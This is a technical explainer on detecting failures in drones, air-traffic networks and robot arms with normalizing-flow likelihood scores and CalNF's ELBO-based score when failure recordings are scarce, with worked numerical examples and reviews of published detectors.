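# Detecting failures in drones, air traffic and robots with normalizing-flow likelihood scores when failure data are scarce

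## What is a failure detector, and why are there so few failures to train it on?

A failure detector is a program that reads a machine's operating data and raises an alarm when the machine malfunctions. Engineers build them for systems such as drones, airline networks and robot arms. Many detectors compute how probable the current data would be under normal operation and treat improbable data as a possible sign of failure. One tool for this is a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples. Engineers can easily collect examples of normal operation, but they usually have few examples of failure.

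Recordings of failures can be much scarcer than recordings of normal operation. Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019), in *ALFA*, published recordings of an autonomous model plane with a two-metre wingspan whose engine and control surfaces they disabled in mid-air. In two of the flights they froze the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that tips the nose up or down. Those two flights contain 181 seconds of normal flying before the fault and 23 seconds after it. The project's raw logs run to many hours, so anyone building a detector for a stuck elevator on this plane has plenty of normal flight data but very little data on the failure.

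### From telemetry to an alarm

A vehicle's telemetry is the stream of sensor readings, commands and states that it records. In ALFA, this includes the pitch angle commanded by the autopilot and the one measured by the sensors, both recorded at least 20 times a second. The two angles can diverge when the elevator is stuck.

Engineers distinguish between faults, failures and anomalies, but they don't all use the terms in the same way. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system, and a failure as a permanent interruption of the system's ability to perform a required function. Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026), in *UAV-SEAD*, a collection of drone flight logs, define an anomaly as a deviation from expected behaviour, which may or may not indicate a fault. On these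 definitions, the jammed elevator is a fault, the gap between commanded and measured pitch is an anomaly, and the failure comes when the plane can no longer fly its course. NASA counts any malfunction of an item's intended function as a failure, which would include the jammed elevator. Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rare Event Modeling with Self-Regularized Normalizing Flows*, likewise call flights with disabled control surfaces failures. From here on, "failure" has this wider sense. A detector has access only to the anomaly, so someone still has to work out what caused it.

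We need a probability density to measure how unusual a reading is. Airspeed varies continuously, so the chance of exactly 20 metres per second is zero. The density p(x) is the probability per unit of speed near x, and the area under its curve between two speeds is the chance of a reading between them. Suppose a drone's airspeed in normal cruise follows a bell curve with a mean of 20 metres per second and a standard deviation of 1. The density is then about 0.40 at 20 metres per second and about 0.00013 at 24.

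Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as a point x where the density of normal behaviour is no higher than some threshold τ, that is, p(x) ≤ τ. Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign turns the density into an anomaly score,

s(x) = −log p(x),

which is high where the density is low. In the airspeed example the score is 0.9 at 20 metres per second and 8.9 at 24.

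A score only ranks observations, so someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. One way is to pick the score that a small share of normal recordings exceed. If that share is 5 percent, the threshold in the example is 2.84, and the alarm goes off at any speed below about 18.0 or above about 22.0 metres per second. At ten readings a second, that is one false alarm every two seconds, on average, in normal flight. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed failures.

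Real telemetry has many channels. *TGTV* (2026), a detector for drones, takes as input raw ALFA recordings with 31 channels. The combination of values across channels often matters. For example, an elevator in the neutral position is normal, and so is a command to raise the nose, but the two together for several seconds are not. A useful density therefore has to cover the channels jointly, or give the probability of the plane's next state given the command it has just received.

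Some quantities, called latent variables, never appear in the telemetry and have to be inferred from what can be observed. MIT's *Learning how to predict rare kinds of failures* (2025) gives an example from the scheduling crisis at Southwest Airlines in December 2022. No public data showed how many reserve aircraft were at each airport, so the researchers inferred the numbers from arrivals, departures and delays. Because different numbers of reserve aircraft could explain the same delays, the result is a distribution over possible values.

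### Three ways to train a detector

The easiest option is to train on normal data only. The model learns what ordinary operation looks like and treats anything improbable as suspect. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for robot arms on tasks such as folding a towel. They fitted a score to successful runs and used other successful runs to set a threshold that changes during the task. A model trained this way has no information about which deviations matter, so an unfamiliar but harmless situation can score as high as a dangerous one. The approach also depends on the training recordings being free of faults. Ruff and colleagues give the example of an industrial machine that had already begun to degrade, unnoticed, while its data were being collected, so the model learns the damage as part of ordinary operation.

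Engineers can also add a few known failures to the normal data. Ding, Pang and Shen (2022), in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, point out that a few are often available, such as defective parts found in random quality checks or lesions that radiologists have confirmed. CalNF, Dawson and colleagues' method, takes this approach and can train on as little as one failed flight.

With many labelled examples of both normal operation and failure, detection becomes ordinary classification. *LiteInception* (2026), a diagnosis system for light aircraft, sorts recordings into 19 known categories of fault. *TGTV* trains on 46 labelled ALFA flights, 36 of them faulty, which yield 46,885 time steps. However, only two of those flights have an elevator label. Readings taken a tenth of a second apart in one flight are nearly identical, so thousands of them are not equivalent to thousands of separate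 failures.

Researchers name these settings inconsistently. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) notes that "semi-supervised" has been used both for training on labelled normal data alone and for training that includes labelled anomalies. Ruff and colleagues call the first use "confusing terminology" and treat that setting as practically the same as unsupervised learning. Ding and colleagues say "supervised" when they have as few as ten anomalies. Dawson and colleagues compare CalNF with a detector they call "supervised", but one of the works they cite for it is *CFLOW-AD* (Gudovskiy, Ishizaka and Kozuka, 2021), which has "unsupervised" in its full title and is meant for cases where anomaly examples are "completely missing". A reader who relied on these names would misjudge what that comparison tests. It is safer to name detectors by their training data: a *detector trained on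 normal data only*, a *detector trained on a few failures*, and a *supervised detector*, meaning a classifier trained on many examples labelled normal or failed.

### A new instance or a new type

Suppose a detector learns from one of the two stuck-elevator flights and is tested on the other. The second flight is an unseen instance of a failure type that was in the training data. An engine failure would be an unseen type. Papers describe both as "unseen" failures, but detecting one is a very different achievement from detecting the other. Success on the second elevator flight shows that the model has learned more than the quirks of a single recording, but it is little evidence that the model can detect engine failures.

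Ding and colleagues call anomalies from known classes "gray swans" and those from unknown classes "black swans". In their experiments on images, a detector trained with ten known anomalies was better than one trained only on normal images at finding other anomalies of the same classes. On images of tiles, however, it was worse at finding new classes, because it had overfitted to the defects in its training data. New classes can look very different from known ones; in their example, colour stains on leather look nothing like folds or cuts. A few examples of failure can therefore make a detector worse at finding other kinds of failure. These experiments don't show whether the same happens with telemetry, but the mechanism is not specific to images. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* explains that classification assumes members of a class resemble one another, while anomalies need have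 nothing in common except that they are not normal.

A classifier with a fixed list of faults can confidently mislabel a new one. *LiteInception* has no category for unknown faults, so it could assign a new fault to one of its 19 known types, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Some researchers now test on new types directly. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026), a study of industrial defects, trains with a few labelled anomalies from some categories and tests only on normal samples and anomalies from other categories.

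The boundaries between failure types are partly a matter of choice. ALFA lists a stuck left aileron, a stuck right aileron and two stuck ailerons as separate faults (ailerons are the surfaces on the wings that roll the plane). *TGTV* puts them all under a single aileron label. If a detector is trained on left-aileron failures and tested on right-aileron ones, the test failures are a new type under ALFA's labels but a new instance of a known type under *TGTV*'s. A claim about "unseen" failures therefore means little unless the reader knows which flights were used for training.

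### Why failures are scarce

Safe systems rarely fail. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million commercial flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. The accidents were also of many kinds, including tail strikes, landing gear problems and runway excursions. None involved loss of control in flight, a leading cause of deaths, so the year's flights provided no new examples of it for training a detector.

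Drones are less reliable, but Kabaoglu and Sariel write that it can still take hundreds of flights to encounter one natural anomaly. Their own collection contains more anomalies than that suggests. It has 52 hours of real flight in 1,396 logs, of which 2 hours and 32 minutes are anomalous. But half of the anomalous time involves position data from sources such as cameras. Mechanical and electrical problems, the category closest to a stuck elevator, account for less than 13 minutes.

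Staging failures is expensive and sometimes dangerous. Keipour and colleagues mention the price of the hardware, the time the tests take and the risk of losing control of the aircraft. They kept a safety pilot ready to take over and left out failures the pilot could not have recovered from, such as an elevator stuck all the way down. The existing recordings therefore lean towards milder failures and lack the ones that are most important to detect.

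Robot arms are a partial exception, since a dropped block harms nobody. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collects 1,176 failed attempts from public sources. But the recorded failures still cover too few of the ways a robot can fail. Xu and colleagues show six ways one robot failed at the simple job of putting a square on a peg. It let the square slip early or late, left it tilted in one of three ways, or never picked it up. They argue that failures are too diverse to list in advance.

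Even a failure that has occurred may be of little use for training if nobody establishes what it was. According to IATA, states completed only 63 percent of accident reports for 2019 to 2023 in line with their treaty obligations. Regional figures ranged from 19 percent in Africa to 81 percent in the Commonwealth of Independent States. Kabaoglu and Sariel had the logs of every flight but still left 141 flights uncategorised, because something looked wrong and the evidence was too thin or too ambiguous to say what.

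### How far simulation helps

An engineer can quickly simulate a jammed elevator a thousand times, and many researchers use similar methods. *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026) notes that a substantial part of recent work on drone faults still relies on simulation or test rigs, and that most real flight tests cover only hovering or short missions.

Some simulated failures do occur in real drones. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes a tool that searches for faults in small drones by sending them unusual sequences of commands in simulation. Four of six faults found this way recurred in field tests. The other two, which involved the drone's virtual boundary and its emergency behaviour, came from differences between the simulator and the real aircraft.

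Artificial failures can also contain traces of how they were made. Many robot benchmarks include failures made by altering a recording of a success or pairing it with the wrong instruction. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that a detector can score well by recognising the alteration. When they tested detectors on 14 independent sources, all five models fine-tuned to spot robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from. This result is consistent with their warning, but fine-tuning can also damage a model in other ways.

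The most direct measurement comes from Le, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *RflyMAD*, a set of 5,629 drone flights of which only 497 are real. They trained a classifier to recognise a weakened motor on a hovering drone. Half the samples were faulty, so guessing would be right about half the time. The classifier was right on 63 percent of samples from real flights when trained on pure simulation, and on 56 percent when trained on a simulation that ran on a real autopilot. When they added a tenth of their real training data, some 40 samples, accuracy rose to about 96 percent with either kind of simulation. However, they drew training and test samples at random from a single pool of 600, so both sets may contain pieces of the same flight, and accuracy could well be lower on flights absent from the training data.

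## How does a normalizing flow score an observation?

The airspeed example above assumed that normal readings follow a bell curve, which makes their density easy to calculate. Real telemetry rarely has such a simple shape. A drone may have two usual speeds, for instance, and its pitch depends on the latest command. A normalizing flow learns a function that transforms such readings into numbers that follow a bell curve, then calculates the density of the original reading from the density of the transformed one.

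### The change-of-variables formula

The function that transforms the reading x into the number z must be smooth and invertible, so that each x corresponds to exactly one z and vice versa. The distribution of z is called the base distribution. It is usually a standard normal, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Now take a tiny interval of width dx around x. The function maps it to an interval of width dz around z. Every reading in the first interval lands in the second, so the two hold the same probability: p(x)|dx| = p(z)|dz|. Dividing by |dx| and taking logarithms gives

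log p(x) = log p(z) + log |dz/dx|.

The first term measures how typical the transformed number is under the base distribution, and the second corrects for stretching. Where the function stretches the interval, it spreads the same probability over a wider range, so the density at x is higher than the density at z.

With D channels, x and z are lists of D numbers and the intervals become small volumes. The derivative becomes the Jacobian, a D-by-D matrix that records how each output changes with each input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the function changes volume, so the formula becomes

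log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det dz/dx|.

*Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019), a standard review, mostly defines the function in the opposite direction, from z to x, which reverses the sign of the second term.

Suppose a flow has learned the function z = (x − 10)/2. A reading of 10 gives z = 0, where the log-density of the standard normal is −0.92. The slope dz/dx is 1/2, and adding its logarithm, −0.69, gives a log-likelihood score of about −1.61. A reading of 16 gives z = 3, where the log-density of the standard normal is −5.42, so the score is about −6.11. The density at 16 is about 90 times lower than at 10.

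The second term is the same for both readings because this function is a straight line. With a curved function, the term varies between readings, and leaving it out could change which reading looks more suspicious. The score also depends on units. Converting a speed from metres per second to kilometres per hour lowers every log-density by 1.28, so a threshold chosen for one unit is wrong for the other.

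### Coupling layers

Flows get their flexibility from stacking many simple functions, or layers. The stack is invertible if each layer is, and its log-determinant is the sum of the layers' log-determinants. But an ordinary neural network layer may have no inverse, and the computation needed for a general determinant grows with the cube of the number of channels.

A coupling layer avoids both problems. It splits the channels into two parts and passes the first part on unchanged. A neural network takes the first part as input and outputs a shift and a scale for each channel in the second.

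Take a plane's commanded pitch x₁ and measured pitch x₂. The layer computes

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = (x₂ − m(x₁)) / s(x₁),

where the network supplies m, the pitch it expects after that command, and s, the usual spread. If the command is 10 degrees and the network outputs m = 10 and s = 2, we have the one-variable example again. A measured pitch of 10 degrees contributes −1.61 to the score and a measured pitch of 4 degrees contributes −6.11. If the command is 4 degrees and the network outputs m = 4 and s = 2, the same measured pitch of 4 degrees contributes −1.61. The layer can therefore pick up the mismatch that a stuck elevator produces.

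Undoing the layer is easy. Since z₁ equals x₁, we can run the same network on z₁ to get m and s, and then compute x₂ = m + s·z₂. We don't have to invert the network itself, so it can be as complicated as we like.

The determinant is also easy to compute. The top row of the Jacobian is (1, 0), because z₁ does not depend on x₂, and the bottom row is (∂z₂/∂x₁, 1/s). This matrix is triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, 1/s, and the complicated entry ∂z₂/∂x₁ does not affect it. With more channels, the time needed to compute the determinant grows in proportion to D instead of D cubed.

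A coupling layer leaves part of its input unchanged, so the next layer swaps the parts, as in Real NVP, a widely used flow. The related masked autoregressive flow transforms each channel using all the channels before it. It can score a reading in one pass but takes about D times as long to generate a new one, where D is the number of channels. Slow generation matters little for a failure detector, which only needs scores.

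### Spline flows and conditional flows

Shifting and scaling a bell curve only produces another bell curve. Stacked layers can do more, but Durkan, Bekasov and colleagues point out in *Neural Spline Flows* (2019) that they may still struggle with distributions that have several peaks. For example, if a drone normally flies at either 15 or 25 metres per second and hardly ever at 20, the density of its speed has two peaks with a deep valley between them.

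A spline flow replaces the straight line with a rising curve made of many pieces. The density at x is the base density times the slope of the curve, so a curve that is steep near 15 and 25 and almost flat near 20 produces the two peaks. In Durkan and colleagues' version, each piece is a ratio of two quadratic functions. For a curve with K pieces, the network outputs 3K − 1 numbers per channel, which set the widths and heights of the pieces and the slopes where they meet. Because the curve always rises, it has an inverse, found by solving a quadratic equation. Outside a chosen range the curve becomes a straight line with slope 1, so extreme readings still get a score.

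On two-dimensional test data, two of these spline layers with 128 pieces each could fit distributions with potentially hundreds of peaks, while shift-and-scale layers had great difficulty fitting them. Dawson and colleagues chose a spline flow with three stacked transforms for CalNF. They also tried masked autoregressive flows, which trained faster but performed slightly worse.

Readings confined to a fixed range need an extra step, because a normal base distribution covers the whole number line. *Unbinned extraction of γ from B→DK with normalizing flows* (2026), a particle-physics analysis that uses spline coupling layers, first maps coordinates between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. The same step would suit position readings from a control surface that can only move between two stops.

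A conditional flow computes log p(x | h), where h is additional information such as the current command or recent readings. In *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting via Conditioned Normalizing Flows*, Rasul, Sheikh and colleagues (2020) feed h to the networks that produce the shifts and scales. The flow never has to invert those networks, so adding h doesn't change the formula for the determinant.

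Conditioning changes what the score measures. A flow that models command and pitch jointly gives a low score to a rare command even if the plane follows it perfectly. Modelling pitch given the command avoids this, although the flow may be less accurate for commands that are rare in the training data. CalNF and RC-NF, a detector for robot arms, also use conditional flows. CalNF conditions on a label that distinguishes normal from failure data.

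### Training and the alarm

Engineers usually train a flow by maximum likelihood. For a detector trained only on normal data, they adjust the networks' weights to maximize the average log p(x) over the normal recordings.

Training has to balance the two terms of the formula. A flow could raise the first term by squeezing every reading towards z = 0, where the base density is highest, but this would reduce the slope and lower the second term. Suppose the training readings have mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and the function is z = (x − 10)/s. The average log-likelihood is highest, at −2.11, when s = 2, so maximum likelihood recovers the true standard deviation. The average drops to −3.92 for s = 20, which squeezes the readings too much, and to −8.23 for s = 0.5, which stretches them too much.

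After training, an observation with low likelihood raises an alarm. If the anomaly score is −log p(x), the readings of 10 and 16 in the example score 1.61 and 6.11, so a threshold of 5 would flag only the second. *Detecting Multivariate Time Series Anomalies with Zero Known Label* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sets the threshold at the upper quartile of the training scores plus 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles, so a few unnoticed anomalies in the training data have little effect on it. *conDENSE* (Moore and Morelli, 2024) instead uses extreme value theory, which estimates how high the largest normal scores are likely to go. Neither method needs labelled failures, but both rely on failures having low density, and the flow assigns some failures a higher density than normal operation.

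### Scoring a recording over time

A single reading may look normal even when it is part of an abnormal sequence. For example, a pitch of 4 degrees is unremarkable unless the plane's pitch was 15 degrees a tenth of a second earlier. Flows take the sequence into account in two ways.

One option is to treat a whole window of readings as a single observation. This captures patterns within the window, but sixty readings from each of 51 sensors make 3,060 numbers, and it is hard to learn a density over so many. An alarm also applies to the whole window, so it doesn't show when the trouble began.

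The other is to score each reading given the readings before it. The two are closely related, because the log-density of a window is the sum of these conditional scores:

log p(x₁, …, x_T) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

Rasul and colleagues summarise the past with a recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size memory after each reading, or with a transformer, which can use any earlier reading directly. They built their model for forecasting, but its conditional density can also serve as an alarm score. Moore and Morelli's summary covers a window that includes the reading under test, so some information about that reading can leak into the prediction and make an anomaly seem more likely than it should.

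Conditioning on the past works less well for lasting failures. Once an elevator has been stuck for a few seconds, the recent past also contains the failure. A model that predicts the next pitch from the last few pitches may then predict the readings fairly well, and the alarm can fade while the elevator is still stuck.

### A worked case: the temporal-conditioned flow

*Temporal-Conditioned Normalizing Flows for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Baumgartner, Langseth and colleagues, March 2026) describes a detector of this second kind, called tcNF. It is a Real NVP flow whose coupling layers receive information about up to 100 previous readings. The simplest version, tcNF-base, passes in the raw readings. Others first compress them with a small neural network, and one version, tcNF-stateful, keeps a running memory of everything since the start of the recording. The anomaly score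 is the negative log-likelihood of the current reading given that history.

The team tested it on 70 short synthetic sequences, four long "semi-realistic" ones and five public datasets. These public datasets cover a water-treatment testbed under attack (SWaT), people entering and leaving a building (CalIt2), attacks on a simulated industrial plant (GHL), road traffic (Metro) and computer servers (SMD). None involves drones or robots. The main baseline was Real NVP without history, which isolates the effect of conditioning. The team also compared it with published results for simpler methods, such as k-means, which groups data into clusters, and IF-LOF, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest.

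The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores as more suspicious than a random normal reading. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Data | Real NVP | tcNF-base | Best tcNF version | Best other method listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-realistic sequences | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 (IF-LOF) |
| SWaT | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 (DDANF, an autoencoder with a flow) |
| CalIt2 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.92 (k-means) |
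| GHL | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.89 | none |
| Metro | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.67 | none |
| SMD | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.97 (k-means) |

History helped most with smooth signals. On the synthetic wave-shaped sequences, tcNF-base averaged 0.90 and Real NVP 0.54. History also helped on GHL, but on three of the five public collections even the best version of tcNF only tied Real NVP or did slightly worse, which contradicts Baumgartner and colleagues' statement that tcNF "consistently outperforms" it. On CalIt2, every version except tcNF-stateful scored far below 0.5, so most anomalies looked more probable than normal readings. K-means, a much simpler method, beat every version of tcNF on both collections where the team listed a result for it.

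The team attributes much of this to signals that jump abruptly, as in SWaT, CalIt2 and Metro. On the synthetic data, tcNF also struggled more with changes in a signal's mean, variance or trend. These changes persist, so the fading described above may be part of the reason. On the server data, one version raised alarms late and kept raising them after the anomaly had ended, while tcNF-base reacted early but soon stopped detecting the anomaly. The team suggests that IF-LOF did better on the semi-realistic sequences partly because it works offline, while tcNF scores readings as they arrive.

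Baumgartner and colleagues found that short recordings of clean normal behaviour were generally better for training than longer ones that might contain unnoticed anomalies. Although the flow trains without labels, they used labelled anomalies to choose its settings on the synthetic and semi-realistic sequences. An engineer with no recorded failures could not do that, so those results may overstate how well the method works when failures are scarce.

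### Many linked sensors

Two earlier designs deal with systems in which many sensors affect one another. *Graph-Augmented Normalizing Flows for Anomaly Detection of Multiple Time Series* (Dai and Chen, 2022) introduced GANF, which learns a graph of the sensors along with the flow. An arrow from one sensor to another means that the second sensor's density depends on the first. GANF scores each sensor given its own past and the readings of the sensors that point to it, then adds up the scores over a 60-second window. Because the graph has no loops, the sum is a true joint log-density. A low total usually comes from one or a few sensors, so engineers can trace an alarm to them.

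Zhou and colleagues' MTGFlow replaces the fixed graph with links computed for each window, because relations between sensors can change over time. It also gives each sensor its own base distribution. Since every sensor can depend on every other, the combined score is no longer an exact joint log-density, though it can still rank windows. Zhou and colleagues report AUROC gains of up to 5 percentage points over earlier methods, including GANF.

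### What an exact density adds to reconstruction error

Many detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a reading and then tries to rebuild it. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the distance between the original reading and the rebuilt one. Moore and Morelli use "reconstruction error" more broadly, for any distance between a reading and a model's single best guess, and argue that this distance can be a poor measure of how probable the reading is.

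The drone that flies at 15 or 25 metres per second illustrates their argument. Suppose it spends half its time near each speed, with a standard deviation of 1, and a model predicts 15. A reading of 25 is 10 away from the prediction and a reading of 20 is 5 away, so the error makes the common speed look more anomalous than the rare one. The density gives the right order, with an anomaly score of 1.6 at 25 and 13.4 at 20. This problem mostly affects models that forecast a reading. An autoencoder receives the reading as input, so it may reproduce both common speeds well. But its error still measures how well it can rebuild a reading, which may not match how often such readings occur.

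Unlike a plain error, a density also accounts for noise. Suppose the measured pitch is 3 degrees away from the expected pitch. If the usual spread is 0.5 degrees, as it might be in calm air, the anomaly score is 18.2. If the spread is 3 degrees, as in gusty wind, the score is only 2.5. Log-densities can also be combined across channels without hand-chosen weights, which would be needed to add an error in degrees to an error in metres per second.

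"Exact" here means that the flow computes its own learned density without approximation. That density can still describe normal operation badly, so experiments have to show whether exactness improves detection. Moore and Morelli acknowledge that earlier deep density models tended to do worse than models based on reconstruction error. Dai and Chen found the opposite for GANF, which reached an AUROC of 0.80 on SWaT, against 0.77 for an autoencoder. On data from a large US power grid, the gap was wider, at 0.71 against 0.54, although the labels were noisy and incomplete.

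Dai and Chen also tested two simpler flows on that grid. One took all the sensors as a single large input, as the autoencoder did, and its AUROC was 0.54, about the same as the autoencoder's. The other treated the sensors as independent, scored each one separately, and reached 0.63. More than half of GANF's improvement over the autoencoder therefore came without learned links between sensors, and the graph added the rest. On a second, smaller grid, both simpler flows reached 0.64, compared with 0.56 for the autoencoder and 0.68 for the full GANF. An exact density thus helped in most of these comparisons, but it made almost no difference on the larger grid when the flow took all the sensors as one input.

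## What does an ELBO score measure?

The flows described so far learn the distribution of the readings. A flow can also learn the distribution of hidden causes behind the readings, such as how strongly a drone responds to its commands. Papamakarios and colleagues treat this second use separately and call it inference. CalNF uses its flow this way, so it can't score a drone's readings with the change-of-variables formula alone. Its alarm score is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which depends on how well the causes inferred from past failures predict a new observation.

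### Hidden causes and the readings they produce

CalNF uses three kinds of quantity: the observation x, the known context y, and the latent variables z, or hidden causes. (The change-of-variables formula used z for the transformed reading, which is called u here.) An engineer supplies a model p(x | z; y), which gives the density of the observation for any assumed causes in a given context.

For the drone, x is the plane's orientation at the next time step, and y consists of its current orientation q and the commanded orientation q̂. Each orientation has three angles: roll, pitch and yaw. Dawson and colleagues model the plane's rates of rotation as

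ω = Aq + K(q̂ − q) + d + noise.

The matrix A describes how the current orientation affects the rotation, K describes how strongly the plane corrects a difference between its commanded and actual orientation, and d is a constant drift. Ordinary geometry then turns the rates into the next orientation. A and K have nine entries each and d has three, so z consists of 21 numbers. A stuck elevator should mainly affect the entry of K that links pitch commands to pitch, bringing it close to zero because the plane no longer responds to those commands.

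The air-traffic version replaces this equation with a simulation of queues. The context is the flight schedule, and the observations are the actual departure and arrival times. The latent variables include average travel times between airports and the average time a runway takes to handle each plane. The simulation moves through the day in 15-minute steps. It delays a departure if the airport has no aircraft available, and otherwise adds the plane to a runway queue shared with arriving planes.

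To infer the causes z from the observations, we need the posterior, which is the distribution over z given the observations. It usually has no exact formula, so CalNF approximates it with a flow q(z), which draws a random u from a bell curve and transforms it into a plausible z. *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows* (Rezende and Mohamed, 2015) proposed flows for approximating posteriors because simpler approximations, such as independent bell curves, often can't match the true posterior and tend to understate the uncertainty.

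Suppose the drone's pitch stays near 5 degrees throughout a recorded failure. A pitch effect of 0.2 degrees per second per degree with no drift then predicts nearly the same rotation as a drift of 1 degree per second with no pitch effect. The recording therefore constrains the combined effect of pitch and drift, but not each value separately. The shape of the distribution matters because a flow can represent this trade-off, which independent bell curves can't.

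The method was originally meant to explain failures. Dawson's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Breaking things so you don't have to*, presents it as a way for designers to infer which factors may have contributed to a failure. Detecting failures is a secondary use of the same posterior.

### Deriving the bound

The likelihood of an observation averages over every cause that might have produced it:

p(x; y) = ∫ p(x | z; y) p(z) dz.

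Here p(z) is the prior, the distribution over causes before anyone has seen the data. An integral over 21 variables is usually too hard to compute exactly, so we need a substitute.

*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives one in a few steps. The joint density of observation and causes is p(x, z; y) = p(x | z; y) p(z). By the definition of conditional probability, p(x; y) = p(x, z; y) / p(z | x; y) for any z. Taking logarithms, then adding and subtracting log q(z), gives

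log p(x; y) = [log p(x, z; y) − log q(z)] + [log q(z) − log p(z | x; y)].

The left side doesn't depend on z, so it stays the same if we average both sides over values of z drawn from q. Writing E for that average, we get

log p(x; y) = E[log p(x, z; y) − log q(z)] + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | x; y)).

The first term on the right is the ELBO. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from the posterior for this observation. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The ELBO therefore never exceeds the log-likelihood, and the gap between them equals this divergence. Statisticians call it the variational gap or, as in *Tight Bounds for Jensen's Gap with Applications to Variational Inference* (2025), Jensen's gap.

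The gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood depends on how q is obtained. A variational autoencoder uses a network to compute a new q for each observation. If the network does this well, the gap stays small and the ELBO can be used in place of the log-likelihood. CalNF instead learns one q from the recorded failures and uses it for every new observation, so the gap can be very large and differs between observations.

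### The CalNF detection score

A trained CalNF model contains a posterior for normal operation, the nominal posterior, and one for failure. To score a new observation, Dawson and colleagues draw ten values of z from the failure posterior and compute

score(x, y) = (1/10) Σ [log p(x, z_s; y) − log q(z_s)],

where s runs from 1 to 10. This estimates the ELBO of the observation under the failure posterior.

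We can see what the score depends on by splitting the joint density into p(x | z; y) and p(z), as Rezende and Mohamed do:

ELBO = E[log p(x | z; y)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The second term compares the failure posterior with the prior. Neither changes with the test observation, so the term is constant and doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking depends only on the first term, which measures how well the causes inferred from past failures predict the observation.

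A high score therefore means the observation resembles the known failure. The anomaly score −log p(x), by contrast, is high when an observation is improbable under normal operation. Dawson and colleagues don't state whether a high or a low ELBO should raise the alarm, so treating a high score as the sign of failure is an inference from the formula.

The second term is constant in the exact ELBO, but its estimate may vary. If each observation gets ten new samples, the average of log p(z_s) − log q(z_s) changes from one observation to the next. For a bell-shaped posterior over 21 variables and a much broader prior, this adds noise unrelated to the observation, with a standard deviation of about 1. Reusing the same ten samples for every observation, or dropping the term, would remove this noise. Dawson and colleagues give the number of samples but don't say whether they reuse them.

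The two uses of a flow are the same when no variables are hidden. Dawson and colleagues also tested CalNF on images, where z is observed directly, so the ELBO reduces to the ordinary log-likelihood.

### An example with one hidden cause

Suppose a single cause z produces a reading x = z + noise, where the noise follows a standard normal distribution. From past failures, the flow has learned a failure posterior with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. The nominal posterior has mean 0 and the same standard deviation. For a posterior with mean m, the expected log-density of a reading is

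E[log p(x | z)] = −0.92 − ½[(x − m)² + 0.25].

The −0.92 comes from the height of the bell curve, and the 0.25 is the variance of the posterior. The table leaves out the constant KL term.

| Reading | Under the nominal posterior | Under the failure posterior | Failure minus nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (the known failure) | −4.96 | −1.06 | 3.9 |
| 0 (normal operation) | −1.04 | −5.54 | −4.5 |
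| −6 (a different failure) | −19.0 | −41.5 | −22.5 |
| 6 (a stronger form of the known failure) | −19.0 | −5.54 | 13.5 |

The failure posterior gives the known failure a score 4.5 higher than the normal reading, so an alarm that triggers on high scores catches it. Sampling error is small compared with this gap, since the estimate for the normal reading has a standard error of about 0.5 with ten samples.

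The reading of −6 comes from a new type of failure that pushes z in the opposite direction. It scores −41.5, so the detector ranks it as less failure-like than normal operation. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch it would also set off the alarm for every normal reading near 0. The nominal posterior gives it −19.0, far below the −1.04 it gives the normal reading, so a detector that looks for readings improbable under that posterior would catch it easily.

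Adding a prior shows that the score is a poor guide to the log-likelihood it bounds. If the prior for z has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the KL term is 2.04, and the full ELBO is −3.11 for the known failure and −7.59 for the normal reading. Their log-likelihoods, −2.51 and −1.72, are in the opposite order. The ELBO separates the two correctly because the gap between it and the log-likelihood is only 0.60 for the failure but 5.86 for the normal reading. A large gap means that the failure posterior explains the reading poorly, which is what this detector needs to measure.

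### Nominal likelihood, failure likelihood and their ratio

A detector can use a model of normal operation, a model of failure, or both. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025) discusses flows that model normal operation, while CalNF includes a model of failure. With both models, an engineer can compute the likelihood ratio, p(x | failure) / p(x | normal), or its logarithm, which is the difference between the two log-likelihoods.

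The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which builds on *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933), applies to a choice between two fully specified distributions. It states that, among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, the one that raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold detects the most failures.

Adding a small range of readings to the alarm zone causes false alarms in proportion to the range's probability under normal operation, and catches failures in proportion to its probability under failure. The way to catch the most failures within a fixed limit on false alarms is to start with the ranges that catch the most failures per false alarm, which are those with the highest ratio of probability under failure to probability under normal operation.

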